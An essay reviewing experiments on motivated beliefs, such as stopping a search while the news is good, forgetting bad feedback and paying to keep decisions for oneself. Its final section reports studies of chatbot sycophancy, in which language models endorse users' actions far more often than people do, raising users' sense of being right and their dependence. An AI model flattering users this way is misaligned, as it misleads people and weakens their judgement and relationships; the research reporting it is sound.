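A participant who leaves the charity envelope shut makes a single decision about her beliefs before she has learned anything. Outside the laboratory, news usually arrives in pieces, so people have more chances to influence what they end up believing. They can stop looking once they like what they have found, avoid thinking through an unwelcome hint, or forget a disappointing result. A person controls her beliefs to the extent that such choices and habits affect them. Bénabou and Henkel arrange these choices and habits roughly in order. A person first decides whether to receive any information, and later whether to look for more given what she has learned. She then interprets and remembers it, more or less faithfully, and she may never let herself consider some questions.

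This control is much weaker than believing at will, which means adopting a belief simply because one wants to. None of these experiments shows that people can do that, and the sums they give up to avoid information suggest that they can't. Someone who could believe whatever she liked could take the herpes test, read the result and still think she was healthy, so she would have no reason to give up $10 to avoid the test.

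### Stopping while the news is good

Heese and Chen's *Fishing for Good News* describes an experiment in Bonn in which 496 people chose between two options, one of which would cost a stranger €4. They knew there was a 35 per cent chance that option X was the harmless one. For about half of them, X paid a bonus of €1.25, while the others earned the same whichever option they chose.

Before choosing, participants could draw balls from a virtual box for as long as they liked, putting each ball back before drawing again. The box held 60 white balls and 40 black ones if X was harmless, and 40 white and 60 black if X was harmful. Drawing was free and so quick that anyone could be almost certain within half a minute. After every draw, the screen showed the correct probability that X was harmless, so nobody had to work it out.

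Some participants had to draw at least one ball. When it was white, 21 per cent of those with a bonus at stake stopped there, compared with 3 per cent of those without. The chance that X was harmless had risen only to 45 per cent, so X was still more likely than not to hurt the stranger. When the first ball was black, 7 per cent of those with a bonus stopped, compared with 12 per cent of the others. Over the whole search, people with a bonus were about 25 per cent less likely to stop after any given draw if they had seen mostly black balls, and about 15 per cent more likely to stop if they had seen mostly white ones.

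Every ball provides genuine evidence, and the screen calculates the probabilities correctly, but the rule for stopping still affects how often a person ends up believing that X is harmless. Suppose a woman stops as soon as she has drawn two more white balls than black, which puts the chance that X is harmless at 55 per cent. Otherwise she goes on until she is practically certain that X is harmful. If X is harmless, she will eventually get the two extra white balls. If X is harmful, she will still get them 44 per cent of the time by luck. She therefore takes the bonus in about 64 cases out of 100, believing each time that X is probably harmless, although it is harmless in only 35 of them. The average probability she assigns to X being harmless is still 35 per cent, as Bayes' rule requires, because in the other 36 cases that probability ends up close to zero.

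Searching more after bad news does not necessarily leave the stranger worse off than if the person choosing had nothing to gain. People without a bonus often stopped searching when they were only fairly sure, and 27 per cent of them chose the harmful option. Among people with a bonus, 32 per cent did, a difference that could be due to chance. Heese and Chen estimate that 38 per cent of people with a bonus would have chosen it if they had searched like those without one. The extra searching after bad news apparently prevented some of the harm that the bonus would otherwise have caused.

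In Eil and Rao's experiment, people wanted more information after good news but not after bad news. Part of the reason may be that the experiment offered participants their exact rank all at once. Heese and Chen's participants could get information a little at a time and stop whenever they wanted, and a run of white balls could still earn them the bonus.

### Not thinking it through

People who receive news still have to work out what it means. If a school says only that a pupil came in the top ten, she probably came tenth, because the school would otherwise have claimed something better. In *Motivated Skepticism*, Hagenbach and Saucet (2022) tested whether people draw this kind of conclusion less readily when it is unwelcome and about themselves.

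They analysed 2,000 games played by 200 people in Berlin. In each game, one participant, the reader, had to guess a rank from first to fifth. Another, the sender, knew the rank and sent a message about it that had to be true but could be vague, such as "between first and third". Some senders earned more if the reader guessed a good rank, and others earned more if she guessed a bad one. The reader knew which kind of sender she faced, so a sceptical reader should assume the worst rank in a message from the first kind and the best rank in a message from the second.

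For some readers, the rank was their own result on an intelligence test compared with four other people. For the rest, it was random. The senders did not know which kind of rank a reader had, so they had no reason to spare anyone's feelings. The table shows how sceptical the readers were on average, from 0 if they always made the guess furthest from the sceptical one to 1 if they always made the sceptical guess.

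| What the rank measured | Scepticism pointed to the best rank | Scepticism pointed to the worst rank |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random numbers) | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| The reader's own intelligence | 0.69 | 0.47 |

Readers were clearly less sceptical when scepticism implied that they had done badly on the test, but they were not reliably more sceptical when it implied that they had done well, since the difference between 0.64 and 0.69 could be due to chance. Believing a flattering message could cost readers money, because if the computer picked that game for payment, they lost €1 for each rank their guess was off.

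Hagenbach and Saucet later proposed two models that could produce this behaviour. In one, the reader reaches the sceptical conclusion and then adjusts her belief as she pleases, which would come close to believing at will. In the other, she reasons in steps, and how many steps she takes depends on whether she likes the conclusion they lead to. Both models fit the results, which therefore don't show that anyone believes at will.

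People can also reject unwelcome news by deciding that its source is unreliable. In *The Fake News Effect* (2024), Thaler asked Americans politically charged factual questions. Each participant gave a guess she thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. She then saw a message saying that the true answer was higher or lower than her guess, and judged whether it came from a truthful source or a false one. Because she thought both messages equally likely to be true, neither should have affected her trust in the source. Yet people trusted a message more if it favoured their own party. Their existing opinions can't explain this, because their guesses already reflected those opinions.

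Wanting something to be true does not seem to be enough to bias what people believe. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2024) reports experiments with more than 1,500 people on subjects such as cancer survival, infant mortality and other people's happiness. On average, they trusted good news no more than bad, and the estimate was precise. Most people would like the good news on these subjects to be true, but it has no bearing on their own abilities.

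### Forgetting the bad result

Even people who accept bad news may not remember it. In *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* (2020), Zimmermann gave participants partial feedback on an intelligence test and measured their beliefs either soon afterwards or a month later. At first, negative feedback lowered people's opinion of their performance. After a month, much of this effect had disappeared, while the effect of positive feedback had lasted. People also recalled negative feedback less accurately than positive feedback. Paying them more to be accurate reduced the bias, so some could apparently still recall the bad news given enough reason.

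*Investor Memory* (Gödker, Jiao and Smeets, 2024) reports stock-market experiments in which people remembered too many of the gains and too few of the losses on assets they had chosen. They then reinvested too much and overrated their own skill.

In Müller's study, money did little to help some Kenyan parents remember how many children they had once wanted. Respondents had given the number ten or eleven years before, and some were now offered 20 or 40 shillings ($0.20 or $0.40) for recalling it correctly. Forty shillings was about two thirds of a typical respondent's hourly earnings. The money raised the share of correct answers from 34 to 44 per cent among people who had no more children than they had once wanted, but only from 24 to 26 per cent among those who had more. Both groups spent ten to twelve seconds longer on the question when they could earn money, so the second group seems to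 have been trying to remember. Müller concludes that they had partly forgotten the number and were not just refusing to admit it.

False memories like these may also affect the next generation. When advising adolescents on how many children to have, people who overestimated how many they had wanted in the past recommended about half a child more, on average, than other respondents did.

### Giving up 20 shillings to avoid a reminder

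Müller also offered respondents a private look at their old answer. To see it, they had to remind the interviewer at the end of the survey, about half an hour later in the first wave of interviews. Some would also receive 20 shillings for doing so. Without the money, parents with more children than they had once wanted reminded the interviewer about as often as other respondents. The money raised the share who did so by 20 percentage points among the others but by only 8 among these parents. Müller infers that the share of people for whom reminding the interviewer was not worth doing for 20 shillings was 12 percentage points higher among these parents.

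The sum is small, and people only had to pass it up, not pay it themselves. The difference also disappeared in the second wave, when respondents had to wait only 19 minutes on average. Müller thinks this left them too little time to forget or ignore the offer. But if so, some parents in the first wave may have forgotten the offer rather than knowingly turned down the money.

Other evidence suggests that the old answer itself put people off. Interviewers had not reached some respondents ten years earlier, so these people had no old answer to see and could ask for the 20 shillings alone. Among people with four or more children, the share who asked was 11 percentage points lower if the money came with their old answer, but there was no such difference among people with fewer children. The comparison was not randomised, but forgetfulness should have affected both offers alike. When money was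 on offer, about 70 per cent of women with exactly as many children as they had once wanted asked, compared with roughly 50, 40 and 30 per cent of those with one, two and three more.

When money was on offer, parents who had more children than they had once wanted were less willing than others to see the number they had wanted, but only if they had misremembered it. They did not know what they would find, but they seem to have suspected that they wouldn't like it. Müller suggests that they wanted to feel in control of their lives, or did not want to think of any of their children as unwanted.

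Questions that people never let themselves ask are even harder to study. To find out whether someone avoids a question, an experimenter has to mention it, and that may already make the person think about it. Bénabou and Henkel's idea of a mental taboo therefore has less direct evidence behind it than selective searching or forgetting.

### Could it just be poor memory and weak reasoning?

People also forget things and reason badly when they have no stake in the answer, and some of these mistakes happen to be comforting. In *'I would not have done that'*, Sawa, Cremer and colleagues ran three experiments with 500 people and found that participants forgot unsuccessful guesses within minutes without noticing. Participants reconstructed their past decisions partly from memory and partly from what they would decide now. Someone who has since learned the right answer may therefore "remember" choosing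 it, even with no wish to look clever.

The Kenyan parents may have done something similar. *The illusion of stable fertility preferences* (Müller, Hamory and colleagues, 2022) found that most women, when asked how many children they used to want, gave exactly the number they currently wanted. A woman who answers this way and wants more children than she used to will overstate the number she once wanted, whether or not the truth would upset her.

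To separate motives from ordinary mistakes, researchers compare these tasks with similar ones in which people have no reason to prefer one answer over another. Müller asked respondents who had been Kenya's vice-president in the year of their earlier interview. Money raised the share of correct answers by 16 or 17 percentage points in both groups, so parents with more children than they had once wanted could remember better when paid to. But the evidence that these parents responded differently to money on the two questions is weak (p = 0.1). The questions also differ because parents can be misled by their present family size, while the vice-president question has no such misleading clue. A mother of five who once wanted fewer children, and who infers her old wishes from her present family, will get the answer wrong however hard she tries or however much she is paid. The reluctance to see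 the old answer is therefore better evidence of a motive than the failure to remember it.

Hagenbach and Saucet's comparison is stronger. Weak reasoning matters in their experiment, since even readers of meaningless ranks were far from fully sceptical, and people who did better on the intelligence test were more sceptical. But when the sceptical conclusion was flattering, readers reasoned just as well about their own intelligence as about meaningless ranks. Hagenbach and Saucet also measured readers' opinions of themselves beforehand, and report that the result was not due to confident readers sticking to the high opinions they already had.

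Poor memory and weak reasoning can explain very little in Heese and Chen's experiment. The screen displayed the probabilities, and people without a bonus drew from the same boxes. Only the bonus differed, so it must have caused the difference in when people stopped drawing.

### Advisers who want protection from bias

If people can distort their own beliefs, some may want to stop themselves from doing so. *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* (Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, 2023) studied advisers who recommended one of two products to a client and could earn a commission on one of them. An adviser who knows about the commission first can more easily persuade herself that the product that earns it is the better one. If she judges the products before learning about the commission, she can still recommend the worse one for the money, but she will know that it is worse.

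Saccardo and Serra-Garcia let advisers choose whether to judge the products before or after learning their commission. In experiments with more than 9,000 participants, about 30 per cent preferred to judge the products first, and over 40 per cent preferred to see the commission first, even when doing so cost them something.

Advisers who ask to judge the products first apparently expect the commission to influence them, since otherwise the order would hardly matter. Those who ask to see the commission first may want an excuse to recommend the product that pays it, but they may also be curious or think they are immune to bias. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia therefore randomly decided whether advisers got the order they had asked for. Getting it made advice less self-serving among those who wanted to judge first and more self-serving among those who wanted to see the commission first. Curiosity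 alone would not explain the second result. Outsiders could also predict how the order would affect the advice.

So people seem to have some idea of how their beliefs will be biased, although Sawa and colleagues' participants did not notice their own selective forgetting, and the more biased students in Möbius and colleagues' experiment did not correct for their overconfidence. A bias may be easier to foresee than to notice at the time. An adviser can know that commissions sway people, herself included, and still end up entirely convinced that the product that pays her is the better one. More advisers than the 30 per cent who asked for protection may have expected to be swayed, because some of those who chose to see the commission first may have expected it too and not minded.

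## Paying to decide for oneself

The advisers who chose when to learn about their commission controlled what they would know when they made a decision. People also pay to make a decision themselves when they could leave it to someone who would decide just as well. This payment is a control premium, and economists call the authority to make a given choice a decision right.

Most reasons for keeping a decision have nothing to do with valuing control. A woman who refuses to let an adviser manage her savings may overrate her skill, suspect that he would put his interests first, or not know what he would do. She may also feel that she is luckier when she makes the choice herself, which psychologists call the illusion of control. In each case she keeps the decision because she expects to end up richer, though she may be wrong.

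Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, divide what a person gains by deciding for herself into two parts:

gain from deciding = (value of her favourite option − average value of what the other person would pick) + d

The part in brackets is the instrumental value of the decision right, and d is its intrinsic value. Suppose one option is worth 10 to her and the other 6, and she expects the other person to pick the better one three times in four. Leaving the choice to him is then worth 9 on average, so she would pay up to 1 to decide even if she did not care who decided. If she pays 3, d must be at least 2. But if she instead expects him to toss a coin, leaving the choice to him is worth 8 on average, and paying 3 implies only that d is at least 1. To measure d, an experimenter has to find out what she expects of the other person or make her expectations irrelevant.

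### Pricing the gambles afterwards

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013) made expectations irrelevant by looking for the point at which a person does not mind who decides. Participants in Zurich played a game in pairs. The principal began with the decision right and could hand it to the agent. Whoever held it chose one of two projects and an effort level up to 100, which was the project's percentage chance of success. Higher effort cost more.

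The principal named the lowest effort from the agent at which she would delegate the decision to him. The agent had already committed to an effort level, which she did not know, and he received the decision only if that level was at least her minimum. As with a bid in the random-price mechanism, she could not gain by naming a figure other than her true minimum.

In one version of the game, a successful project earned the principal 220 points if she had chosen it and 190 if the agent had chosen the one he preferred. A failed project earned her 100. If she kept control, her best choice was an effort of 60, which cost her 36 points and left her with 136 on average. If she delegated, an effort of 40 from the agent would also earn her 136 on average, because he would bear the cost. A principal who cared only about her average earnings would therefore delegate to any agent offering 40 or more.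 If she demanded 50, she would be treating 136 points with control as equal to 145 without it, as if control were worth 9 points to her.

The principal might also demand 50 because of her attitude to risk or her feelings about the agent's earnings. Bartling and colleagues therefore had each principal value the gambles that her own choices had produced, two from each of ten games. One came from keeping control and the other from delegating at her stated minimum. The gambles appeared in random order, without any mention of the game, and she stated the certain sum she would accept in place of each (its certainty equivalent). If she valued the gamble from keeping control at 100 and the one from delegating at 110, but had been indifferent between them in the game, control itself was worth 10 to her.

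On average, the 69 principals valued the delegation gambles 16.7 per cent more than the control gambles, and 83 per cent of them valued the delegation gambles more. When Bartling and colleagues doubled all the payoffs, the value of control also roughly doubled, so it was not a small fixed sum that would be trivial in larger decisions. Principals also valued control more when the agent's interests were closer to their own. Distrust would have had the opposite effect, since principals have more reason to distrust an agent whose interests differ from theirs.

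The method works only if people feel the same about risk in both parts of the experiment. Average earnings from the delegation gambles were only 7.1 per cent higher than from the gambles for keeping control, which were often riskier because the principal paid for her effort even if the project failed. If people mind risk more in a bare gamble than in a project they are running, some of the 16.7 per cent reflects that difference.

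Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, repeated the experiment in France and Japan and still found a positive value of control after adjusting for how prone participants were to the illusion of control. The illusion is another possible explanation for that value because whoever held the decision right could also roll the dice that settled whether the project succeeded.

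### Betting on oneself or on a partner

Another approach is to ask people what they expect, as Owens, Grossman and Fackler did in *The Control Premium* (2014). Participants estimated their own chance of answering a quiz question correctly and their partner's chance of answering a different one. They then chose whether to bet on themselves or their partner, and the bet paid only if that person later answered correctly. If each bet pays $10, someone who gives herself a 60 per cent chance and her partner 70 per cent gives up $1 on average by betting on herself.

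*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) reports that participants bet on themselves 64.9 per cent of the time, although by their own estimates they would have earned most by doing so 56.4 per cent of the time. The average participant was willing to give up 8 to 15 per cent of expected earnings to keep control. Overconfidence can't explain the gap between the two rates, because participants' estimates already include any overconfidence. It does partly explain why they bet on themselves 20 per cent more often than people who judge their chances accurately and maximise their earnings would. Owens and colleagues conclude that only a control premium can explain 34 per cent of that excess.

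The result depends on people giving honest estimates. A participant who says 60 per cent out of modesty but privately thinks 75 will seem to be paying for control when she is only betting on whoever she thinks is more likely to win. The partner also doesn't decide anything for her, so she may be paying to earn the money by her own efforts rather than to make a decision herself.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues asked 50 participants to pick the better of two shapes in each round. The outcomes were random, so skill couldn't help and participants were right half the time. After 120 rounds of practice, they could leave each pick to an adviser, a computer algorithm with a stated success rate and fee. In some rounds a correct pick earned £10, and in others a wrong one lost £10.

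Half the advisers were worth hiring, but participants hired only about 29 per cent of them. They kept the choice in 47 per cent of the cases where an adviser would have earned them more, and gave it up in only 5 per cent of the cases where an adviser would have earned them less. In the rounds with gains, an adviser had to offer an average return of £8.15 before participants were as likely as not to hire him, although their own picks earned £5 on average. Participants believed their own picks were right 57 per cent of the time. After allowing for that belief, the control premium was £2.50 for gains and £3.53 for losses. Participants hired advisers about equally often for losses and gains, which gives no sign that they handed over potentially painful choices to avoid regret.

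A premium of £2.50 is about 44 per cent of what participants thought they would earn by choosing for themselves, which is much more than other experimenters have found. The task may have encouraged them to keep choosing. They had been told to look for the rules, "if any", that made some shapes better, and they estimated their overall accuracy only once, at the end. A participant who thought she was right 57 per cent of the time overall might still have felt 80 per cent sure about one pair. Keeping that choice would then have reflected overconfidence that her overall estimate did not show.

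### Making the options equally good

Freundt and colleagues avoid relying on such estimates by offering people two options they like equally. Neither choice can then leave a person worse off, so the bracketed part of the formula is zero whatever she thinks of her own judgement or anyone else's.

Their participants first made ten choices between two gambles. The first gamble stayed the same throughout, with a 75 per cent chance of paying 1,600 points and a 25 per cent chance of paying 600. The second was equally likely to pay 600 points or a larger sum, which changed from choice to choice. Someone who didn't mind risk would like the two equally when the larger sum was 2,100, while a more cautious person would want more. A computer program used each answer to pick the next sum and estimated the sum at which the person would like both gambles equally. It also tested whether the person's answers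 were consistent.

She then received a pair of gambles matched to that estimate and faced ten more decisions. In each, she could choose between the gambles herself, at a price that varied, or let another participant choose for her. Sometimes the price was negative, and she earned a bonus for choosing. The other participant was paid the same whatever he chose, so he had no reason to favour either gamble.

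Among 1,422 people recruited online, 54 per cent would pay to choose for themselves, 27 per cent would pay to have someone else choose, and 19 per cent would pay for neither. Those who wanted to choose would pay an average of 14 per cent of the gamble's expected value, while those who wanted someone else to choose would pay 9 per cent. Across all participants, the average payment to choose for oneself was 5 per cent, or 67 points (worth less than 7 pence), and the median was 12 points.

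The matching seems to have worked, since people who kept the choice picked each gamble about half the time. For the half of the sample with the most consistent answers, Freundt and colleagues estimate that picking the better gamble could have added less than 1 per cent to its value, yet these participants' average premium was 5.6 per cent. The results were similar among students in a laboratory, where the sums were larger, though the median student would pay nothing. Freundt and colleagues left out 370 online participants whose indifference point they could not find.

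Some of the 27 per cent may like having chance decide between two equally good options, and may treat the other participant's choice as a coin toss. Others may not want to be responsible for the outcome. In either case, an average that combines them with the people who want to choose hides the two groups' opposite preferences, as the average price of an exam rank did.

Even this method measures only how people feel once someone has offered to take the choice away. Freundt and colleagues point out that a person who pays to keep a choice might have been better off if somebody had just given her one of the gambles without asking.

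### How large is the premium?

A person can also lose control without anyone else gaining it. *Taking a Load Off* (Korting, 2019) gives the example of a household that values an hour of air conditioning at $3. Two electricity contracts charge $0.75 an hour on nine days out of ten. On the tenth day, one raises the price to $3.35 and the other switches the air conditioner off. The household will go without air conditioning that day under either contract, so it should value them equally. If it prefers the contract that raises the price, it is apparently willing to pay to switch the air conditioner off itself.

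Korting's participants searched for words in a grid for $1 a word. They had 30 seconds and could usually buy 30 more. A participant in her experiment might have a 90 per cent chance of being able to buy the time at a low price and a 10 per cent chance of not being able to buy it at all. Korting asked what fixed price would be just as good. For someone who doesn't mind risk and places no value on control, the answer is:

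fixed price = (1 − p) × low price + p × the most she would pay for the extra time

Here p is the chance of losing the option. With the household's figures, the fixed price is 0.9 × $0.75 + 0.1 × $3, or about $0.98. If she would accept a fixed price of $1.17, her control premium is 20 per cent.

The average premium in the experiment was 9 to 32 per cent, and it rose almost in proportion to both the stakes and the chance of losing control. Since no other person was involved, distrust can't explain it. But the reasons participants gave suggest that they overestimated the instrumental value of the option to buy more time. To the extent that they did, Korting's figure overstates the option's intrinsic value.

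| Study | What people paid to keep | Average premium | Share with a positive premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartling and colleagues | The right to run a project | 16.7% of the gamble's value | 83% |
| Ferreira and colleagues | The same | 13–25% | 89% |
| Owens and colleagues | A bet on their own answer | 8–15% of expected earnings | Not given |
| Korting | The option to buy more time | 9–32% of the option's predicted price | 76% |
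| Freundt and colleagues | A choice between two equally good gambles | 5% of expected value | 54% |

Freundt and colleagues think their premium is lower because their method removes more of the other reasons for keeping a choice. That seems plausible, but choosing between two equally good gambles is also dull, and people may care less about keeping that choice than about running their own project. The percentages are also calculated from different bases, so the table gives only a rough comparison.

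### Do people know what they are giving up?

At the end of their experiment, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues asked participants how often they had been right about whether to delegate. The average answer was very close to the true rate of about three times in four. People who rated themselves lower tended to have done worse, though the correlations were modest (0.38 for losses and 0.27 for gains, the second only marginally significant). The researchers conclude that participants knowingly lost money by keeping control.

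The answers do not fully support this conclusion. A participant can know that she got a quarter of the decisions wrong without realising that her mistakes cost her about 70 pence a round, or that nearly all of them were failures to delegate. Freundt and colleagues' study provides better evidence, because participants saw the price of choosing before each decision, so those who paid knew the cost even if they did not know why they wanted to choose.

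### Independence, power or self-reliance

People may want control because they dislike being subject to another person's decision (independence), enjoy deciding what happens to someone else (power), or want to carry out their own decisions (self-reliance). Ferreira and colleagues separated these motives by changing who would take over in Bartling and colleagues' game. In some sessions, another person took over. In others, a computer program did, and it either decided on behalf of a person who had no say or affected only the principal.

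| Who decides if the principal delegates | Possible motives for keeping control | Value of control in France (points) | Value of control in Japan (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | Independence, power, self-reliance | 41 | 19 |
| A program acting for another person | Power, self-reliance | 42 | 31 |
| A program alone | Self-reliance | 37 | 41 |

A desire for independence would make the figure in the first row higher than the second, and a desire for power would make the second higher than the third. In France, where 37 points were worth about €0.90, the three figures hardly differ. In Japan, principals seemed to value control less when another person was involved, though the evidence for this is weak. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that self-reliance was the only significant motive for wanting control in either country.

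Ferreira and colleagues call the whole last row self-reliance, but it includes anything that makes people keep control when nobody else is involved. If people judge risk differently when they are running a project, for example, that would count too. Ferreira and colleagues tested whether people were simply avoiding a random device, and found no sign of it. Each figure is based on only about 40 to 60 principals, so the researchers could have missed a moderate desire for independence or power.

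Freundt and colleagues got a different result when they replaced the other participant with a coin toss. The average premium fell from 67 points to 33, and among the people with the most consistent answers it was no longer clearly above zero. These participants apparently did mind having another person decide for them. Neri and Rommeswinkel, whose experiment Ferreira and colleagues describe, also found that people valued independence, but found no sign that they valued power or freedom of choice.

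The difference may come from when people make up their minds. In Bartling and colleagues' game, a principal picks a project and an effort level before she learns whether she will keep control, so if she loses control, her plan is not used. Freundt and colleagues' participants decided whether to delegate before choosing between the two gambles. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that once people have made a decision, the wish to see it implemented may crowd out the wish for independence.

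### Is control a matter of self-image?

If a person wants to carry out her own plan even when only a program would replace it, she can't be trying to impress or resist anyone in the game. She may be protecting her self-image. Freundt and colleagues mention that keeping a decision may help someone see herself as competent and in charge of her life. In self-signalling terms, handing the decision over would be evidence to herself that she needs help.

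The sizes of the premiums slightly support this idea. In Owens and colleagues' experiment, betting on a partner meant admitting that the partner was more likely to know the answer. Participants gave up a larger share of their earnings there than in Freundt and colleagues' experiment, where their choice could not reveal anything about their ability. But the two experiments differ in many other ways.

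Freundt and colleagues also found no clear relationship between people's premiums and their answers to standard questionnaires about how capable they feel, how much control they think they have and how much control they want. This is only weak evidence against the self-image explanation, because someone who feels incapable might value deciding more because it reassures her, or might avoid it for fear of failing.

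People may also give up control to protect their self-image, as some may have done when they took $9 instead of playing a $10 dictator game. If self-image helps explain the control premium, people should pay less to keep a decision that is likely to make them see themselves as selfish or foolish. An experimenter could test this by offering people the same decision twice, once when they know they will later learn how well they chose and once when they know they won't. None of these experiments made that comparison, so it remains a reasonable guess that self-image accounts for part of the premium.

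### When deciding is a chore

Some people will also give up a choice to avoid having to think about it. In *When Decisions Require Consideration, People Give Up Control*, Dykstra, Exley and colleagues (2025) gave online workers 18 investment problems, most with five options. For each problem, a worker could pay 25 cents to have their own choice carried out, or pay nothing and accept the choice of "Pat", another worker whose choices were known to be typical.

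Participants who had already solved the same problems, and who would get the option they had picked before if they paid, gave up control 31 per cent of the time. Those who had solved the problems before but had to pick again gave up control 46 per cent of the time. Those who were seeing the problems for the first time, and had to pick an option if they paid, gave up control 55 per cent of the time.

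All three groups knew the same things about Pat, so better information can't explain the difference. Attachment to an earlier choice can't explain all of it either, since the third group had also made one. Most of the difference remained when people already knew the problems and only had to go through the options again. Dykstra and colleagues found the same pattern when they told participants exactly what Pat would choose.

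The 69 per cent who paid to keep their earlier choice may have done so because they preferred the investment they had picked, rather than because they valued control itself. Participants were also much more reluctant to give up control when they knew that Pat's choices were unusual. But many people seem to like having their own decision carried out more than making it, which fits Ferreira and colleagues' finding about self-reliance.

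People are poor at guessing who will give up a choice. Dykstra and colleagues' participants correctly expected younger people to do so more readily, but wrongly expected large differences between women and men, between people with and without degrees, and between Democrats and Republicans. Freundt and colleagues, however, found that men would pay somewhat more than women to choose between equally good gambles.

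A control premium is what a person would pay to make a decision herself, minus what she would pay to avoid the trouble of making it. If she values making a decision at 10 cents but would pay 15 cents to avoid the thought it requires, she will pay up to 5 cents to have someone else decide, even though she values control. In Bartling and colleagues' game, principals who delegated saved no thought, because they had to choose a project and an effort level in any case. Someone who leaves the choice of a pension fund to an employer can avoid reading about the funds, so the premium from that game probably overstates what she would pay to choose the fund herself.

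## Flattery and delegation when the other party is an AI

In most of the experiments so far, people protected their self-image without help, by not looking or by forgetting, and the decisions they paid to keep would otherwise have gone to another person. Chatbots can now tell people they are right and make decisions for them. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user beyond what the facts support. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking a chatbot whether films are getting longer, or whether they are getting shorter. The chatbot will probably agree either way. This is partly because developers train these systems on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly.

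### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 language models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They report that the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did.

That figure seems to be a gap in percentage points. On requests for personal advice, human respondents endorsed what the person had done or planned 39 per cent of the time. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports rates 38 to 55 percentage points higher for the models. The average gap on these requests was 48 points, so the models endorsed the user about 87 per cent of the time, more than twice as often as people did. A relative increase of 49 per cent would have brought the models' rate to only 58 per cent.

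The rates leave out replies that took no clear side, so for a typical model they cover only 885 of the 3,027 replies to requests for advice. The human answers came from professional advice columnists and the most popular replies on Reddit, according to a preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025). These people write for an audience and don't know the person asking, so they may well be less agreeable than a friend would be.

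Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 Reddit posts in which someone described a quarrel and other users decided that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of these cases on average, but the rate ranged from 18 per cent for Google's Gemini to 79 per cent for Qwen, a Chinese model.

### What one agreeable conversation does

In the most realistic of their three experiments, Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot, over eight rounds of messages. The chatbot endorsed what some people had done and disapproved of what the others had done. Those it endorsed rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

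In the other two experiments, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in somebody else's quarrel and read a single reply. The effects were larger. Belief in being right rose by 2.04 and 1.53 points, and willingness to repair the relationship fell by 1.45 and 1.03. People are probably easier to sway about an imaginary quarrel than about one they remember. Participants trusted the reply more when told that a person had written it, but flattery changed their judgement about as much when they thought it came from an AI.

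The experiments compared flattering chatbots with disapproving ones. They had no neutral chatbot because, Cheng and colleagues explain, people often took "neutral" replies as approval. The results therefore can't show how much of each difference came from flattery making people surer of themselves and how much came from criticism making them less sure.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral chatbot, deleting any validating language from its replies in a second step. In one of their experiments, 1,099 people each had one conversation with a chatbot about a conflict. Those who used the flattering chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who used the neutral one, and were no worse at seeing the other side. Blame and willingness to apologise are different measures, but the result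 suggests that criticism may account for a good part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found.

Decisions may be harder to distort than opinions. In an experiment whose abstract Human Progress quotes, 1,500 participants received AI advice on 30 kinds of decision. The AI flattered them and favoured arguments for what they were already inclined to do, yet on average its advice moved them away from that choice. Most of the experts the researchers surveyed had predicted the opposite. One possible reason for the shift is that even a biased adviser mentions a few considerations the person had not thought of.

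### Feeling better than average

Being agreed with on one subject can also improve a person's general opinion of herself. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that brief conversations with agreeable chatbots strengthened people's view that they were better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three experiments with 1,083, 1,019 and 1,183 Americans. Most participants discussed a political question, such as gun control, with a chatbot that either validated or questioned their views, while a control group talked about cats and dogs.

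In the third experiment, some chatbots offered facts and others only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. So people may enjoy one part of flattery and be misled by another.

The effect on self-image may not last. Ibrahim and colleagues had people talk to a flattering chatbot twelve times over three weeks. Afterwards, they rated themselves no more favourably against the average person than did people who had talked to a neutral chatbot. They tended slightly to rate themselves above particular people in their lives, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The topics also differed, since these conversations were about personal dilemmas, some unflattering, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone.

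### Which assistant do people want?

Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, and rated themselves 13 per cent more likely to return to the same source. The likelihood of returning is a stated intention, and participants neither had to return nor would have paid anything to do so.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested something closer to a real choice. They had 500 people describe a personal problem and exchange three rounds of messages with each of three chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one that challenged them. The chatbots were labelled only A, B and C. When asked which one they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6 per cent picked the flattering one. These people were more likely than those who picked another chatbot to say that their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given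 the most useful advice.

That majority doesn't come from a representative sample. The 1,364 people in the three-week study did resemble the US population in age, sex and ethnicity, but the researchers assigned them a chatbot or none, so they didn't choose one. The study found a change in where they wanted to go for advice. By the end, people with the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to consult it as to consult their friends and family. The gap between their inclination to consult the chatbot and to consult friends and family was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than among people with the neutral chatbot.

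They were also slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent as much time with them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people come to judge friends against a chatbot that understands them without effort. The researchers had listed satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so this finding needs to be replicated. The flattering chatbot made people feel better right after a conversation but did not improve their emotional well-being over the three weeks.

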